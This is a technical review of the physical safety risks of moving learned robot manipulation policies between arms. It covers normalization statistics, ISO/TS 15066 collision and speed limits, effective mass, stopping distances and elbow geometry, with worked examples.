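The last stage is the robot's own controller, which converts each command into joint torques and runs much faster than the policy. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes simulated arms whose controllers run at 500 steps a second while the policy runs at 20. An arm still typically took about four policy steps, or 0.2 seconds, to reach a commanded position.

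The effect of this lag depends on where each step is measured from. *ManiSkill2* (2023), a simulation benchmark, offers some controllers that measure it from the hand's current position and others that measure it from the previous target. Suppose that an arm completes only half of each 1 cm step before the next command arrives. If steps are measured from the current position, ten commands move the arm 5 cm, while an arm that keeps up moves 10 cm. If they are measured from the previous target, both arms eventually move 10 cm, but if something blocks the hand, the target keeps moving away from it. A controller that pushes harder as that gap grows would then press harder on the obstacle.

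A controller can also hide an excessive command. According to Moon and colleagues, a common type of joint controller sets its targets without regard to the robot's limits. When a target is too fast, the controller cuts the torque or a safety reflex stops the arm, so the robot lags or halts. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026) treats how far the arm actually moves per command as the practical speed limit. A stronger arm might complete a step that the first robot's weaker arm would have cut short. In that case, the weaker arm would have been part of what limited the policy's speed on the first robot. *SAIL* (2025) adds that faster execution pushes a policy into states unlike those in its training data, where its next output is less reliable.

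### The same weights with another dataset's statistics

Tai argues that a safety review should cover the "executable policy", which includes the neural network as well as the image and text processing, output scale, unnormalization statistics, and controller conventions. Two deployments count as the same policy only if they would produce the same physical actions, with the same probabilities, after every possible history of observations.

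If the wrong statistics replace the right ones, simple arithmetic gives the change in the action. On Tai's 0 to 1 scale, the displacement Δ in each dimension is

Δ = (q01ʷ − q01ᶜ) + z × [(q99ʷ − q01ʷ) − (q99ᶜ − q01ᶜ)]

where w marks the wrong statistics and c the correct ones. The first term is the shift in the bottom of the range, and the second is the change in its width. The invented example gives the same answer this way. An output of 0.5 on the −1 to 1 scale is 0.75 on Tai's scale. Going from ±1 to ±3 cm gives Δ = (−3 + 1) + 0.75 × (6 − 2) = 1 cm, which is the difference between the steps of 0.5 and 1.5 cm.

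Since the formula doesn't involve the model, engineers can check the proposed statistics before the robot moves. Tai's version of this check, ExecSpec, normalizes a sample of recorded actions with the intended statistics. It then converts them back twice, once with the intended statistics and once with the proposed ones, and reports the distance between the two results.

To test whether such displacements matter, Tai replayed recorded demonstrations in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. Each replay used the recorded starting state and the same normalized actions. Only the statistics changed, and Tai took the substitutes from related datasets that an engineer might confuse with the right one. With statistics from the Long group of tasks, success fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 on the Goal group and from 26 out of 26 to 0 on the Spatial group. The gripper commands didn't change,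 so the arm's motion must have caused the failures.

A partial error also caused failures. When Tai moved the statistics a quarter of the way from the right values to the wrong ones, 17 of the 28 Goal demonstrations and 9 of the 26 Spatial ones still succeeded. The size of the displacement only imperfectly predicted whether a replay would succeed. Mixed statistics moved the Goal actions less on average than the Long statistics did (0.132 against 0.199 in the benchmark's action coordinates), yet only 5 of the 28 demonstrations succeeded with them. Even in the group with the smallest displacements, below 0.05, about 29% of replays failed. A large displacement is therefore a good reason to stop a deployment, but a deployment can still be unsafe when the displacement is small.

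These are simulated replays on one kind of robot, with no change of body. A replay can't react to what happens, whereas a working policy receives new images and might correct the error or make it worse. The results also count failed tasks, not collisions, and in those failures the robot may have missed its objects without causing harm.

Hong and colleagues provide evidence from a physical robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five tasks in succession and scored each task from 0 to 100. The average final score was 62.0 when each task's own statistics were used in both training and testing, but 25.9 when the training procedure was the same and every test used the first task's statistics. The swap also affected the joint readings the policy received, so the conversion of its outputs may not explain the entire drop.

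### Is this merely a software bug?

An obvious objection is that Tai's failures come from loading the wrong file, and that loading the right one fixes them. Tai replies that a setting that changes the robot's physical actions is part of the policy, wherever it is stored, and that a review can check it before anything goes wrong. The objection is still right about the cause and the fix. The failures have little to do with what a policy learned or which robot it runs on.

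Normalization errors are hard to dismiss as mere bugs, because careful teams can miss them. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 controlled trials on physical robots. After completing the evaluations, the team at Toyota Research Institute discovered an error in how it had normalized the pre-training data. The models had worked well enough for the error to go unnoticed. In another case, a Hugging Face user who wanted to run π0.5 outside its usual software could not find the normalization statistics among the released files. Someone in that position may well borrow statistics from a similar robot.

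Tai recommends a written record for each deployment that identifies the weights, statistics, control rate, action duration, and whether actions are absolute or relative. Checking against this record would catch a swapped file, but it wouldn't prevent the problem that arises even when every file is correct.

### When the new statistics are correct

A team that fine-tunes a policy for a new robot has to choose between the old statistics and new ones calculated from its own recordings. The documentation on Hugging Face suggests reusing the old ones if the robot matches one from pre-training, but recommends always trying both and keeping whichever works better for the task. Neither choice is an error, but the team may learn nothing from task performance about how the choice affects caution.

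Suppose that a light arm's recordings had a range of ±1 cm of movement per step, and the policy learned to output 0.2 when a hand was near. At 10 steps a second, the arm then moved at 2 cm/s. The recordings from the new arm have a range of ±3 cm per step, and no people appear in them. Fine-tuning with the new statistics teaches the policy suitable outputs for clearing an empty table. If the policy still outputs 0.2 near a hand, the new arm moves at 6 cm/s, or at 12 cm/s if it runs at 20 steps a second. This happens even though the policy has kept its learned behavior and the statistics are correct for the new robot, because the new statistics convert the same output into a larger movement.

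This is an inference from the formula, and a trained network may not preserve its old outputs exactly. But it does show a gap in Tai's check, which compares the proposed statistics with the intended ones. Here the two are identical, so the check would report no displacement. Engineers could run the same calculation with the old robot's statistics as the reference to see how much faster or slower the new robot would move for each old output, particularly the small outputs that the policy produced near people.

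The error can also make a robot needlessly slow, though this would probably harm nobody. oku006's model card for *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task* describes recordings of table clearing that were about five times slower than the DROID average. With statistics from those recordings, an output left over from the original training would produce only about a fifth of its former speed.

The choice of statistics made little difference to prediction error on the demonstrated task. oku006 fine-tuned the policy on 33 recordings, once with the new statistics and once with DROID's, and compared each version's predictions with five other recordings. The average velocity errors were 0.0190 and 0.0187 radians a second, respectively, because fine-tuning had adjusted the outputs to suit either scale. That adjustment depends on examples, so it may not hold in situations missing from the recordings.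 The comparison included no robot trials, so it can't establish how either version moves in practice.

Reusing the old statistics keeps an output of 0.2 at 0.2 cm per step. However, if the new robot's ordinary movements are larger than the old robot's, many of them fall outside the old range. Models that clip their training data would learn shortened versions of those movements, and the robot might then fail at its job.

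### When a motion reverses

Changing the normalization statistics can alter a movement's direction as well as its speed. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to ranges whose midpoint is not zero. In its example, a small upward movement lies below the midpoint of the range in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a WidowX arm, so its normalized value is negative. The range for a UR5 dataset has its midpoint at zero, so converting the negative value with that dataset's statistics produces a downward movement.

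In a hypothetical example, one dataset's vertical range runs from −1 to 3 cm, so its midpoint is 1 cm and an upward step of 0.5 cm has a normalized value of −0.25. On a robot with a range of ±2 cm, −0.25 means 0.5 cm down. A policy that learned to lift the gripper away from a hand could, in principle, lower it instead. This can happen even when the software correctly applies the second robot's statistics, if the policy reuses an output pattern it learned on the first.

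As a remedy, Duan and colleagues propose separating each movement p into a size s and a direction n, so that p = s × n. The direction is a vector of length 1, so its components already lie between −1 and 1, and only the size needs to be normalized with dataset statistics. They treat rotations the same way, with the angle as the size and the axis as the direction.

In simulated tests of Bridge tasks, separating an action's direction from its size made almost no difference when a policy trained on Bridge alone. Success was 40.0% with standard actions and 40.7% with separated ones. Adding four more datasets, which brought the mix to three kinds of arm, lowered success to 33.0% with standard actions but raised it to 43.3% with separated ones. On a physical Franka, the separation raised average success over four tasks from 60.0% to 73.3% without robot pre-training, and from 65.0% to 76.7% with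 it.

Duan and colleagues did not count how often a trained policy reversed a motion, so the gains may come mostly from easier learning. Their method preserves the direction of a motion but does not solve the problem of speed. They calculate new statistics for the size of movements during fine-tuning, so a small output can still produce a faster motion on the new robot.

### Choosing a range that lasts

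A robot that learns new tasks over several months may go through many rounds of fine-tuning, each with its own statistics. Hong and colleagues tested five ways of handling the changing statistics on a robot with two PiPER-X arms. They trained it on five single-arm tasks and five two-arm tasks, teaching each set in two orders. In every case, they replayed some recordings from earlier tasks to limit forgetting.

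| Statistics | Average final score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own | 62.0 | −6.3 |
| The first task's throughout | 77.0 | +0.4 |
| Each task's own in training, the first task's in testing | 25.9 | −1.4 |
| Recalculated at every round | 59.0 | −22.7 |
| Fixed in advance from separate recordings (FAN) | 95.3 | +0.1 |

Recalculating the statistics caused by far the largest losses on earlier tasks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the shifting scale, since each recalculation changes the physical meaning of outputs the policy has already learned. In an ordinary evaluation, the result would look like forgetting. Some of the forgetting that other studies report after fine-tuning could have the same cause, if their statistics changed between rounds.

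Keeping the first task's statistics avoided that shift, but the result depended heavily on which task came first. The average score for the single-arm tasks was 97.2 in one order and 45.7 in the other, which began with pressing a button. Pressing a button moves some joints very little, so its statistics set a narrow scale for them. On that scale, some ordinary movements in later tasks had values up to 12 times as large as on FAN's scale, which made them hard to learn.

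FAN takes its range from eight short recordings that people make before the robot learns any task. An operator moves the arms through the kinds of motion the robot will probably need, such as reaching, pushing and rotating, and the resulting statistics never change. When Hong and colleagues stretched FAN's range to 2.5 times its width, the average score fell by about 24 points in both task orders they tested. With a wider range, the same error in the model's output becomes a larger error in the physical motion.

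With a fixed range, a slow output would keep the same physical size through every round of fine-tuning on one robot. Hong and colleagues did not change the robot, though, and they scored task progress, not caution. Moving to another arm again requires a choice between keeping the old range and fitting a new one. Keeping the old range preserves the meaning of a slow output but may suit the new arm's movements badly. Fitting a new range changes the speed of any old habit that survives.

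## Approach speed, moving mass and stopping distance

Even if unnormalization leaves the speed unchanged, the new arm can be more dangerous than the old one when it approaches a person's hand, because a speed is safe only for a particular arm, load, posture and kind of contact.

The usual way to calculate a safe speed comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 10218-2:2025 has since adopted its contact limits unchanged. One method in ISO/TS 15066, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch a person but not to strike or press too hard. Another, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before contact. A learned habit of slowing near people affects the safety margin under both methods.

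### A collision as two masses and a spring

The specification's collision model treats the arm and the person as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the arm's effective mass, mR, and the effective mass of the body part it hits, mH. The spring represents the person's tissue and has stiffness k. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the speed limit from this model step by step.

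The arm moves at speed v toward a person who is standing still. As the spring compresses, the arm slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, v*. At that moment the compression is greatest, and so is the force. Because the collision conserves momentum,

v* = mR·v / (mR + mH)

The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is in the spring:

½·mR·v² − ½·(mR + mH)·v*² = ½·μ·v², where μ = 1 / (1/mR + 1/mH)

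The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under force F holds F²/(2k) of energy, so F = v·√(k·μ). Keeping F below the limit Fmax gives

v ≤ (Fmax/√k)·√(1/mR + 1/mH)

A hand caught between the robot arm and a table can't move away, so the model treats the hand's mass, mH, as infinite. The 1/mH term then drops out, and the speed limit becomes v ≤ Fmax/√(k·mR).

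*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) expresses the same limit as an energy, Fmax²/(2k). For a clamped hand, with a force limit of 140 N and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the limit is about 0.13 joules. This limit is the same for every arm, but a heavier arm reaches it at a lower speed.

Benzi and colleagues consider the speed limit too strict, partly because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues argue that bouncing makes no difference, because the force peaks before any rebound begins. They are right within the model, because its derivation uses nothing that happens after the peak.

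### The body part and the contact

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for 12 body regions. The table shows five of those regions. Its last two columns give values calculated from the clamped form of the limit for arms with effective masses of 10 and 15 kg.

| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, 10 kg arm | Speed limit, 15 kg arm |
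|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75,000 N/m | 4.4 kg | 0.08 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 0.16 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 40,000 N/m | 2 kg | 0.25 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 0.28 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 35,000 N/m | 40 kg | 0.35 m/s | 0.29 m/s |

The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but the chest is softer, so the arm may approach it about 1.7 times as fast. A policy that learned a suitable speed near people's hands could therefore move the arm too fast near a face, even on its original robot.

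These force limits apply to sustained contact. For the first half second, the specification doubles them for every region except the face and skull, so a hand may briefly receive 280 N. The sustained limits draw on tests in which University of Mainz researchers measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. Exceeding a limit will therefore probably cause pain but may not cause injury. But the tests did not include children or frail people, who may be near a household robot.

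Zanella and colleagues note that the permissible speed also rises in proportion to the contact area, and that the tabulated forces typically assume an area of no more than one square centimeter. A new gripper with narrow fingers, or a fork held in the old gripper, can concentrate the force on a smaller area and make a previously safe speed unsafe.

### How heavy an arm feels

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the arm's effective mass as

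mR = M/2 + mL

where M is the total mass of the arm's moving parts and mL is the payload. The estimate halves the arm's mass but counts the payload in full, so a kilogram in the gripper matters as much as two kilograms of arm.

A typical VLA does not directly measure its payload, and on camera a full metal jug can look the same as an empty one. If operators recorded demonstrations in which the robot carried drinking glasses, and it now carries pots of soup, the policy may approach people at the same speed while holding several more kilograms.

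The standard estimate also ignores posture. A more exact formula gives the effective mass in the direction of impact, u, when the joints are at angles q:

m(q, u) = 1 / (uᵀ·J(q)·M(q)⁻¹·J(q)ᵀ·u)

Here M(q) is the arm's inertia matrix at those joint angles, and J(q), the Jacobian, relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. The formula can be understood through the arm's response to a push of one newton. The term Jᵀ·u converts the push into joint torques, M⁻¹ converts the torques into joint accelerations, and J converts those into an acceleration of the contact point. Mass is force divided by acceleration, so the more the contact point accelerates under this push, the lighter the arm feels.

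A fully stretched arm feels extremely heavy to someone pushing along its length, because no joint can give way in that direction. The same arm may feel light when pushed sideways. Two arms of equal total mass can therefore strike a hand with different force if their joints are at different angles.

The standard and posture-dependent estimates of effective mass can differ widely. In a paper titled *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) obtained 5.54 kg for a Franka arm with the standard estimate and 2.9 kg with the posture-dependent one. Zanella and colleagues averaged the Franka's speed limits over many postures and directions. For contact with a chest that is free to move, the speed limit based on the standard mass was 57% of the posture-dependent average. In some postures, however, the real effective mass is larger than the standard estimate, so the resulting speed limit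 is too high.

For a free hand, the standard mass still allowed 90% of the average speed. A free hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and is easily knocked aside, so the robot arm's mass makes little difference to the peak force. In the model, increasing the robot's effective mass from 10 kg to 15 kg at the same speed raises the force by about 1% on a free hand, 17% on a free chest and 22% on a clamped hand. A change of robot that barely affects a hand in midair can therefore be serious for a hand resting on a table.

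### Carrying one arm's speed to another

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) applies the standard formula to two common arms. The moving parts of a KUKA LBR iiwa weigh about 20 kg and those of a Universal Robots UR10e about 30 kg. Their effective masses without a payload are half that, 10 and 15 kg. For a clamped hand, the speed limit is about 0.16 m/s for the KUKA and 0.13 m/s for the UR10e.

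Suppose a policy learned to approach hands at the KUKA's speed limit and then moved to the UR10e without changing speed. The force on a clamped hand would rise with the square root of the effective mass. The 171 N and 198 N in the table below are calculated from the model, not measured.

| Arm and payload | Effective mass | Speed limit | Force at the KUKA's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA iiwa, no payload | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s | 140 N |
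| UR10e, no payload | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s | 171 N |
| UR10e, 5 kg payload | 20 kg | 0.11 m/s | 198 N |

Changing the arm adds about 31 N, and the payload adds another 27 N. Both increases are within the UR10e's ordinary use, since it can carry up to 12.5 kg. A test with an empty gripper would miss the increase from the payload.

The masses are uncertain. Kirschner and colleagues used the manufacturer's figures for individual joints and put the UR10e's effective mass at 10.87 kg instead of 15 kg. They also gave 6.75 kg for a KUKA iiwa 14, a larger model than the one in the table. With these masses, running the UR10e at the KUKA's speed limit gives a force of about 178 N. The predicted increase depends on the ratio between the masses, so it can still be right even if both masses are wrong.

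### What the force sensors measured

Svarny and colleagues tested the formula by making both arms strike a force sensor 934 times. They fixed the sensor to a table and covered it with damping material to imitate the back of a hand. The arms moved straight down at five speeds from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s, at different heights and distances from the base.

Measured forces varied by more than 100% within one arm's workspace. They generally decreased with distance from the base and height above the table. The full variation was probably larger, because the data exclude readings above 500 N, the sensor's recommended limit.

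At 0.30 m/s, an equation fitted to the UR10e's measurements gives a force of about 454 N at a point 0.61 m from the base and 0.14 m above it, but about 210 N at 0.89 m out and 0.46 m up. The standard formula gives 318 N in both places, so it underestimates the force by about 136 N at the first point and overestimates it by about 108 N at the second.

Posture explains at least part of this pattern. When Svarny and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a simplified three-joint arm, it varied with position in a similar way. They left open whether mass explains the whole effect, because each robot's controller also reacts in the first moments of an impact, and manufacturers keep the details of these controllers secret.

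Kirschner and colleagues found the same problem across four commercial arms. They set speeds that should have kept the force on a clamped hand within the 280 N limit for brief forces, then measured the force with each arm close to its base and farther out. The results ranged from 228 to 427 N. The highest came from a Techman TM5, even though the estimate of its moving mass included parts that do not move, which should have made its speed limit too cautious.

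Using the posture-dependent mass didn't solve the problem. For the Franka, it raised the permissible speed from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s, and the measured forces rose from 289 and 228 N to 413 and 347 N. The standard's overestimate of the Franka's mass had apparently compensated for other errors in the model, so correcting only the mass removed that protection.

A single learned speed is a poor safety rule even on the arm where operators demonstrated it. Operators slow down when they see a person nearby, but nothing prompts them to slow down further when the robot's hand is close to its base. If most demonstrations took place with the arm extended, the policy may have learned a speed that is safe there but too fast near the base. Moving the policy to another robot changes the forces at every point in the workspace and may also change which part is most dangerous.

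Engineers often handle this variation by setting one constant speed based on the worst collision that could happen at a workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. This protects people if the engineers have identified the worst case correctly, but it makes the robot slower than it needs to be in less dangerous situations. A policy trained on demonstrations learns the speeds that operators happened to use, which aren't based on a worst case.

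### Why a slow arm can still crush a hand

The collision model covers the first peak of force. The force after that depends mainly on how the robot reacts. If an arm pins a hand to a table and the controller keeps driving the arm toward a point below the tabletop, the force can keep growing after the arm has almost stopped.

In a simple hypothetical case, a controller makes an arm push with 2,000 N for every meter between its actual and commanded positions. If a person's hand stops the arm 10 cm short of its target, the arm pushes with 200 N. Halving the approach speed gives the person longer to react but doesn't change the final force. The controller's stiffness, the distance to the target and the strength of the motors limit that force, and all three can differ between robots.

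In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) measured how much a robot's reaction to contact affects the force of a collision. They recorded 2,250 collisions with a UR10e, a KUKA iiwa and a KUKA Cybertech, an industrial arm that weighs about 255 kg. In some tests, the arms were fitted with a soft, pressure-sensitive skin that could trigger a stop.

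When the researchers turned off both the iiwa's own collision stop and the skin's, the force on the clamped sensor exceeded 500 N even at low speeds. At 0.2 m/s, the slowest speed in the study, the standard formula predicts only 173 N for this arm. The formula does not account for motors that keep pushing after contact, so the arm's low mass and speed offered much less protection than the formula suggests.

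The type of stop also mattered. On the UR10e, an emergency stop triggered by the skin lowered the peak force by 56% on average, compared with the bare arm on its least restrictive setting. A milder "safeguard" stop lowered it by only 10%. But the emergency stop held the joints in place, so the arm kept pressing on the sensor, whereas with the safeguard stop it generally bounced back. The sustained force after an emergency stop stayed below 140 N in these tests.

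The Cybertech kept pushing against the sensor after impact even with the skin active. Without a skin, it cannot detect a collision and would not stop before causing harm. A policy moved to such an arm from a collaborative one would lose the collaborative arm's protective reaction, which the policy itself had never learned. The demonstrations might not include that reaction, because careful operators rarely let the robot hit anyone.

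In some of the slow collisions, the UR10e behaved as if its effective mass were about 60 kg, although the posture-dependent formula gave 12.5 kg. Svarny and colleagues inferred the larger figure from the force that built up over time, and they suggest that predicting a collision requires accounting for the controller's behavior as well as the mass. Zanella and colleagues add that current standards barely cover long or repeated contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together. A low approach speed doesn't guarantee safety in those tasks.

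### Stopping before contact

A robot that must not touch anyone has to begin stopping while the person is still some distance away. ISO/TS 15066 calls this the protective separation distance. The formula, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets it out, is

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person moves before the robot stops. Sr is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and Ss is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a body part that gets past the sensor before being detected, and Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

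If the robot keeps a constant speed while it reacts and then brakes steadily, the first three terms are

Sh = vh·(Tr + Ts), Sr = vr·Tr, Ss = ½·vr·Ts

where vh and vr are the speeds of the person and the robot toward each other, Tr is the reaction time and Ts is the braking time. When no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, a normal walking pace.

In an invented example, a person walks toward a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward the person at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 0.64 m and the arm 0.25 m, so they need about 0.89 m between them before other allowances are added. A second arm has the same speed and reaction time but takes 0.6 seconds to brake. The person covers 1.12 m and the arm 0.40 m, so the distance needed rises to about 1.52 m.

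Most of the extra 0.63 m comes from the person, who keeps walking for another 0.3 seconds, so looking only at the robot's own stopping distance would miss most of the increase. A policy that learned on the first arm to stop when someone came within 0.9 m would start braking far too late on the second. With the same braking force, the second arm would have to approach no faster than about 0.59 m/s for 0.9 m to be enough.

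The problem is worse if the policy itself has to detect the person. If it carries out chunks of eight actions at 10 actions a second, it may not respond to new images for 0.8 seconds. Raising the reaction time in the example from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds adds 1.82 m to the required distance on either arm. A separate sensor that can stop the robot partway through a chunk avoids this delay.

Stopping distance can also grow on the same robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, wear, surface condition and dirty sensors among the causes. In its worked example, the required separation rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower for 0.156 m, and greater sensor uncertainty for 0.10 m. A person 2 m away, just outside the original distance, would be 0.86 m inside the new one.

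### What manufacturers publish

A team that changes robots can look up part of this information, because manufacturers usually report how long each major joint takes to stop and how far it moves in that time. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) has separate charts for the base and shoulder joints at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum payload, but a single set for the elbow that covers all payloads. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* describes tests of the elbow at 33%, 66% and 100% of both maximum speed and load. ABB's *Robot stopping distances and times* (2023) uses the same three percentages for load and arm extension.

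KUKA's *LBR iiwa* (2016) gives figures for an immediate stop, in which the drives switch off and the brakes engage, at full speed, load and extension. The table compares two models from the same family.

| Joint | iiwa 7: angle and time to stop | iiwa 14: angle and time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2° in 0.182 s | 5.7° in 0.188 s |
| 2 | 5.1° in 0.212 s | 6.0° in 0.200 s |
| 3 | 8.1° in 0.166 s | 9.3° in 0.198 s |
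| 4 | 7.5° in 0.114 s | 3.2° in 0.092 s |

The iiwa 14 is heavier than the smaller arm and carries twice the load. Its first three joints turn farther before stopping, but its fourth turns less than half as far. Each arm was at its own maximum speed and load, so the figures don't isolate the effect of size, but they do show that a heavier robot isn't necessarily slower to stop in every direction.

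At 0.8 m from the first joint, 5.2° is about 7 cm of travel. The tests move one joint at a time, so this is only a rough guide to a real movement. ABB and KUKA warn that stopping can take longer when several joints move together, as they do in most of a learned policy's movements. KUKA describes its figures as averages and advises users to measure stopping in the actual application, then check it at least once a year because brakes wear.

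Some controllers can enforce stopping limits. On the UR10e, a user can set a maximum stopping time and distance, and the controller adjusts the robot's speed to comply. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of only 0.236 m for a UR10e with a maximum speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 cm. But these values cannot all describe the same stop, because steady braking from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds takes 25 cm. To stop within 5 cm in the same time, the robot would have to slow to about 1 m/s first.

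By contrast, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a measured reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.43 seconds for its robot. The person's movement alone then requires 0.85 m of separation. Both calculations start from the same formula, but a distance that is ample in one setup would be dangerous in the other.

### When the old speed only wastes time

Moving a policy from a heavy arm to a light one usually causes delays instead of these problems. If a policy learned to approach hands at the UR10e's limit of 0.13 m/s and then ran on the lighter KUKA, the model gives a force of about 114 N on a clamped hand, below the 140 N limit. Each approach would take about 22% longer than the force limit requires.

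Stopping distances learned on a previous arm can waste even more time. A policy that learned to stop when a person came within 1.52 m would still do so on an arm that needs only 0.89 m. Someone working safely at a bench 1.2 m away could keep that arm stopped all day.

But a lighter arm doesn't always allow a higher speed. At a point 0.8 m from the base and 0.4 m above it, Svarny and colleagues found that the heavier UR10e could move at 0.36 m/s and the lighter KUKA at only 0.20 m/s. The UR10e bounced off the sensor so quickly that they applied the 280 N limit for brief contact. The KUKA stayed in contact, so they applied the 140 N limit for sustained contact. A speed that a policy learned on the UR10e could therefore be too fast for the KUKA.

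This comparison depends on a disputed reading of the specification. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 defines sustained contact partly by whether the body part can move away and partly by how long the contact lasts. If the robot hits a hand on a table and releases it at once, the hand cannot move away, but the contact is too short to meet the second condition. If the 140 N limit applies to both arms, the UR10e's permissible speed at that point falls to 0.16 m/s, and the KUKA is again allowed to move faster.

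## Arm geometry and collisions away from the hand

A person sitting beside a robot may be closer to its elbow than to its hand. Many policies command only the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and the robot's own software computes how the rest of the arm, including the elbow, should move.

### Why policies command only the hand

An instruction to move the hand 5 cm forward means the same thing on a six-joint arm as on a seven-joint one, but a list of joint angles does not. Engineers can therefore combine recordings of hand movements from very different robots, and even recordings made without a robot. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), for example, is a handheld gripper with a camera. A person performs a task with it while software tracks the gripper's position, so the recordings contain no robot arm.

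*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared hand and joint commands in more than 13,000 trials on physical robots and some simulated tasks. Joint commands usually worked better for a single robot with plenty of data. With the stronger of two training methods, they scored 88.0 on average, against 82.9 for hand commands. Hand commands worked better when one policy learned from two kinds of arm, or when the researchers fine-tuned π0. The scores measure progress on the task and don't include collisions.

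Even commands for the hand depend partly on the robot's body. *SPACE* (2026) describes a policy trained on commands recorded from a UR5 arm. On a Franka FR3, the hand stopped well short of its targets, and the policy failed every trial of a cloth task. Success rose to 92% when the policy instead learned the UR5 hand's actual movements and an adapter converted those movements into commands for the FR3.

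Hand commands also leave out the elbow, the forearm and the position of the base. A policy trained on UMI recordings could learn to keep the gripper 20 cm from a person's hand, but it couldn't learn to keep the robot's elbow away, because the data contain no elbow. Joint recordings contain the arm's posture, so a policy could learn from them to keep the elbow tucked in, but the joint angles it learned would suit only one arm.

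### One hand position, several elbows

Consider two simple arms that move only in a horizontal plane. Each has a shoulder joint at the base, an elbow joint and two links of equal length. The links are 40 cm long on the first arm and 50 cm on the second. Both arms hold their hand 60 cm straight ahead of the base. The elbow's distance from the line between base and hand is

h = √(L² − (r/2)²)

where L is the length of each link and r is the distance from base to hand. The first arm's elbow sticks out 26 cm to the side, and the second's sticks out 40 cm. If a person's forearm rests 33 cm to that side, level with the elbow, the first arm misses it and the second hits it. The hands are in the same place, so a policy that sees only through a wrist camera could receive the same image and give the same command in both cases.

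Each of these arms can reach the same point with its elbow on the left or on the right. If joint limits keep a new arm's elbow from bending to the left, it has to bend to the right, where somebody may be standing. Changing sides partway through a task is worse, because the joints have to turn a long way even if the hand ends up where it started. On the first arm, the shoulder would have to turn 83° and the elbow 166°.

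A hand's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, so a six-joint arm can usually reach a given hand pose in only a few postures. A seventh joint lets the elbow swing around the line from shoulder to wrist while the hand stays still. If that line is 60 cm long and the two links are 40 cm each, the elbow could in principle be anywhere on a circle 53 cm across. *HiMoE-VLA* (2025) notes that six- and seven-joint arms follow different joint paths for the same hand motion, so recordings of their joint angles can't be aligned directly.

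The robot's controller sets the point on that circle, so the point can differ between two controllers on the same arm. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, predicts the forearm's path by assuming the smallest joint motion that produces the commanded hand motion. The prediction is approximate because the simulated arm's controller can use a different joint motion.

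### Why joints speed up near full reach

Suppose both simple arms now push their hands straight outward at a steady 0.1 m/s. Each elbow must turn at v/h, where v is the speed of the hand. As the arm straightens, h shrinks and the elbow must turn faster.

| Links | Distance from base to hand | Elbow's distance from the line | Turning speed of elbow joint | Speed of the elbow itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
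| 40 cm | 60 cm | 26 cm | 22°/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 40 cm | 79 cm | 6 cm | 91°/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 40 cm | 79.9 cm | 2 cm | 287°/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 50 cm | 60 cm | 40 cm | 14°/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 50 cm | 79 cm | 31 cm | 19°/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 50 cm | 79.9 cm | 30 cm | 19°/s | 0.08 m/s |

At 80 cm the shorter arm is straight, and the formula gives an infinite speed. This posture is a singularity, where the hand can't move in at least one direction however fast the joints turn. Just before the arm reaches it, the elbow moves ten times as fast as the hand. A policy that learned to keep its hand at 0.1 m/s near people would still keep it at that speed, so a safety check that measured only the hand would miss the fast elbow. The longer arm makes the same hand movement without any surge in speed.

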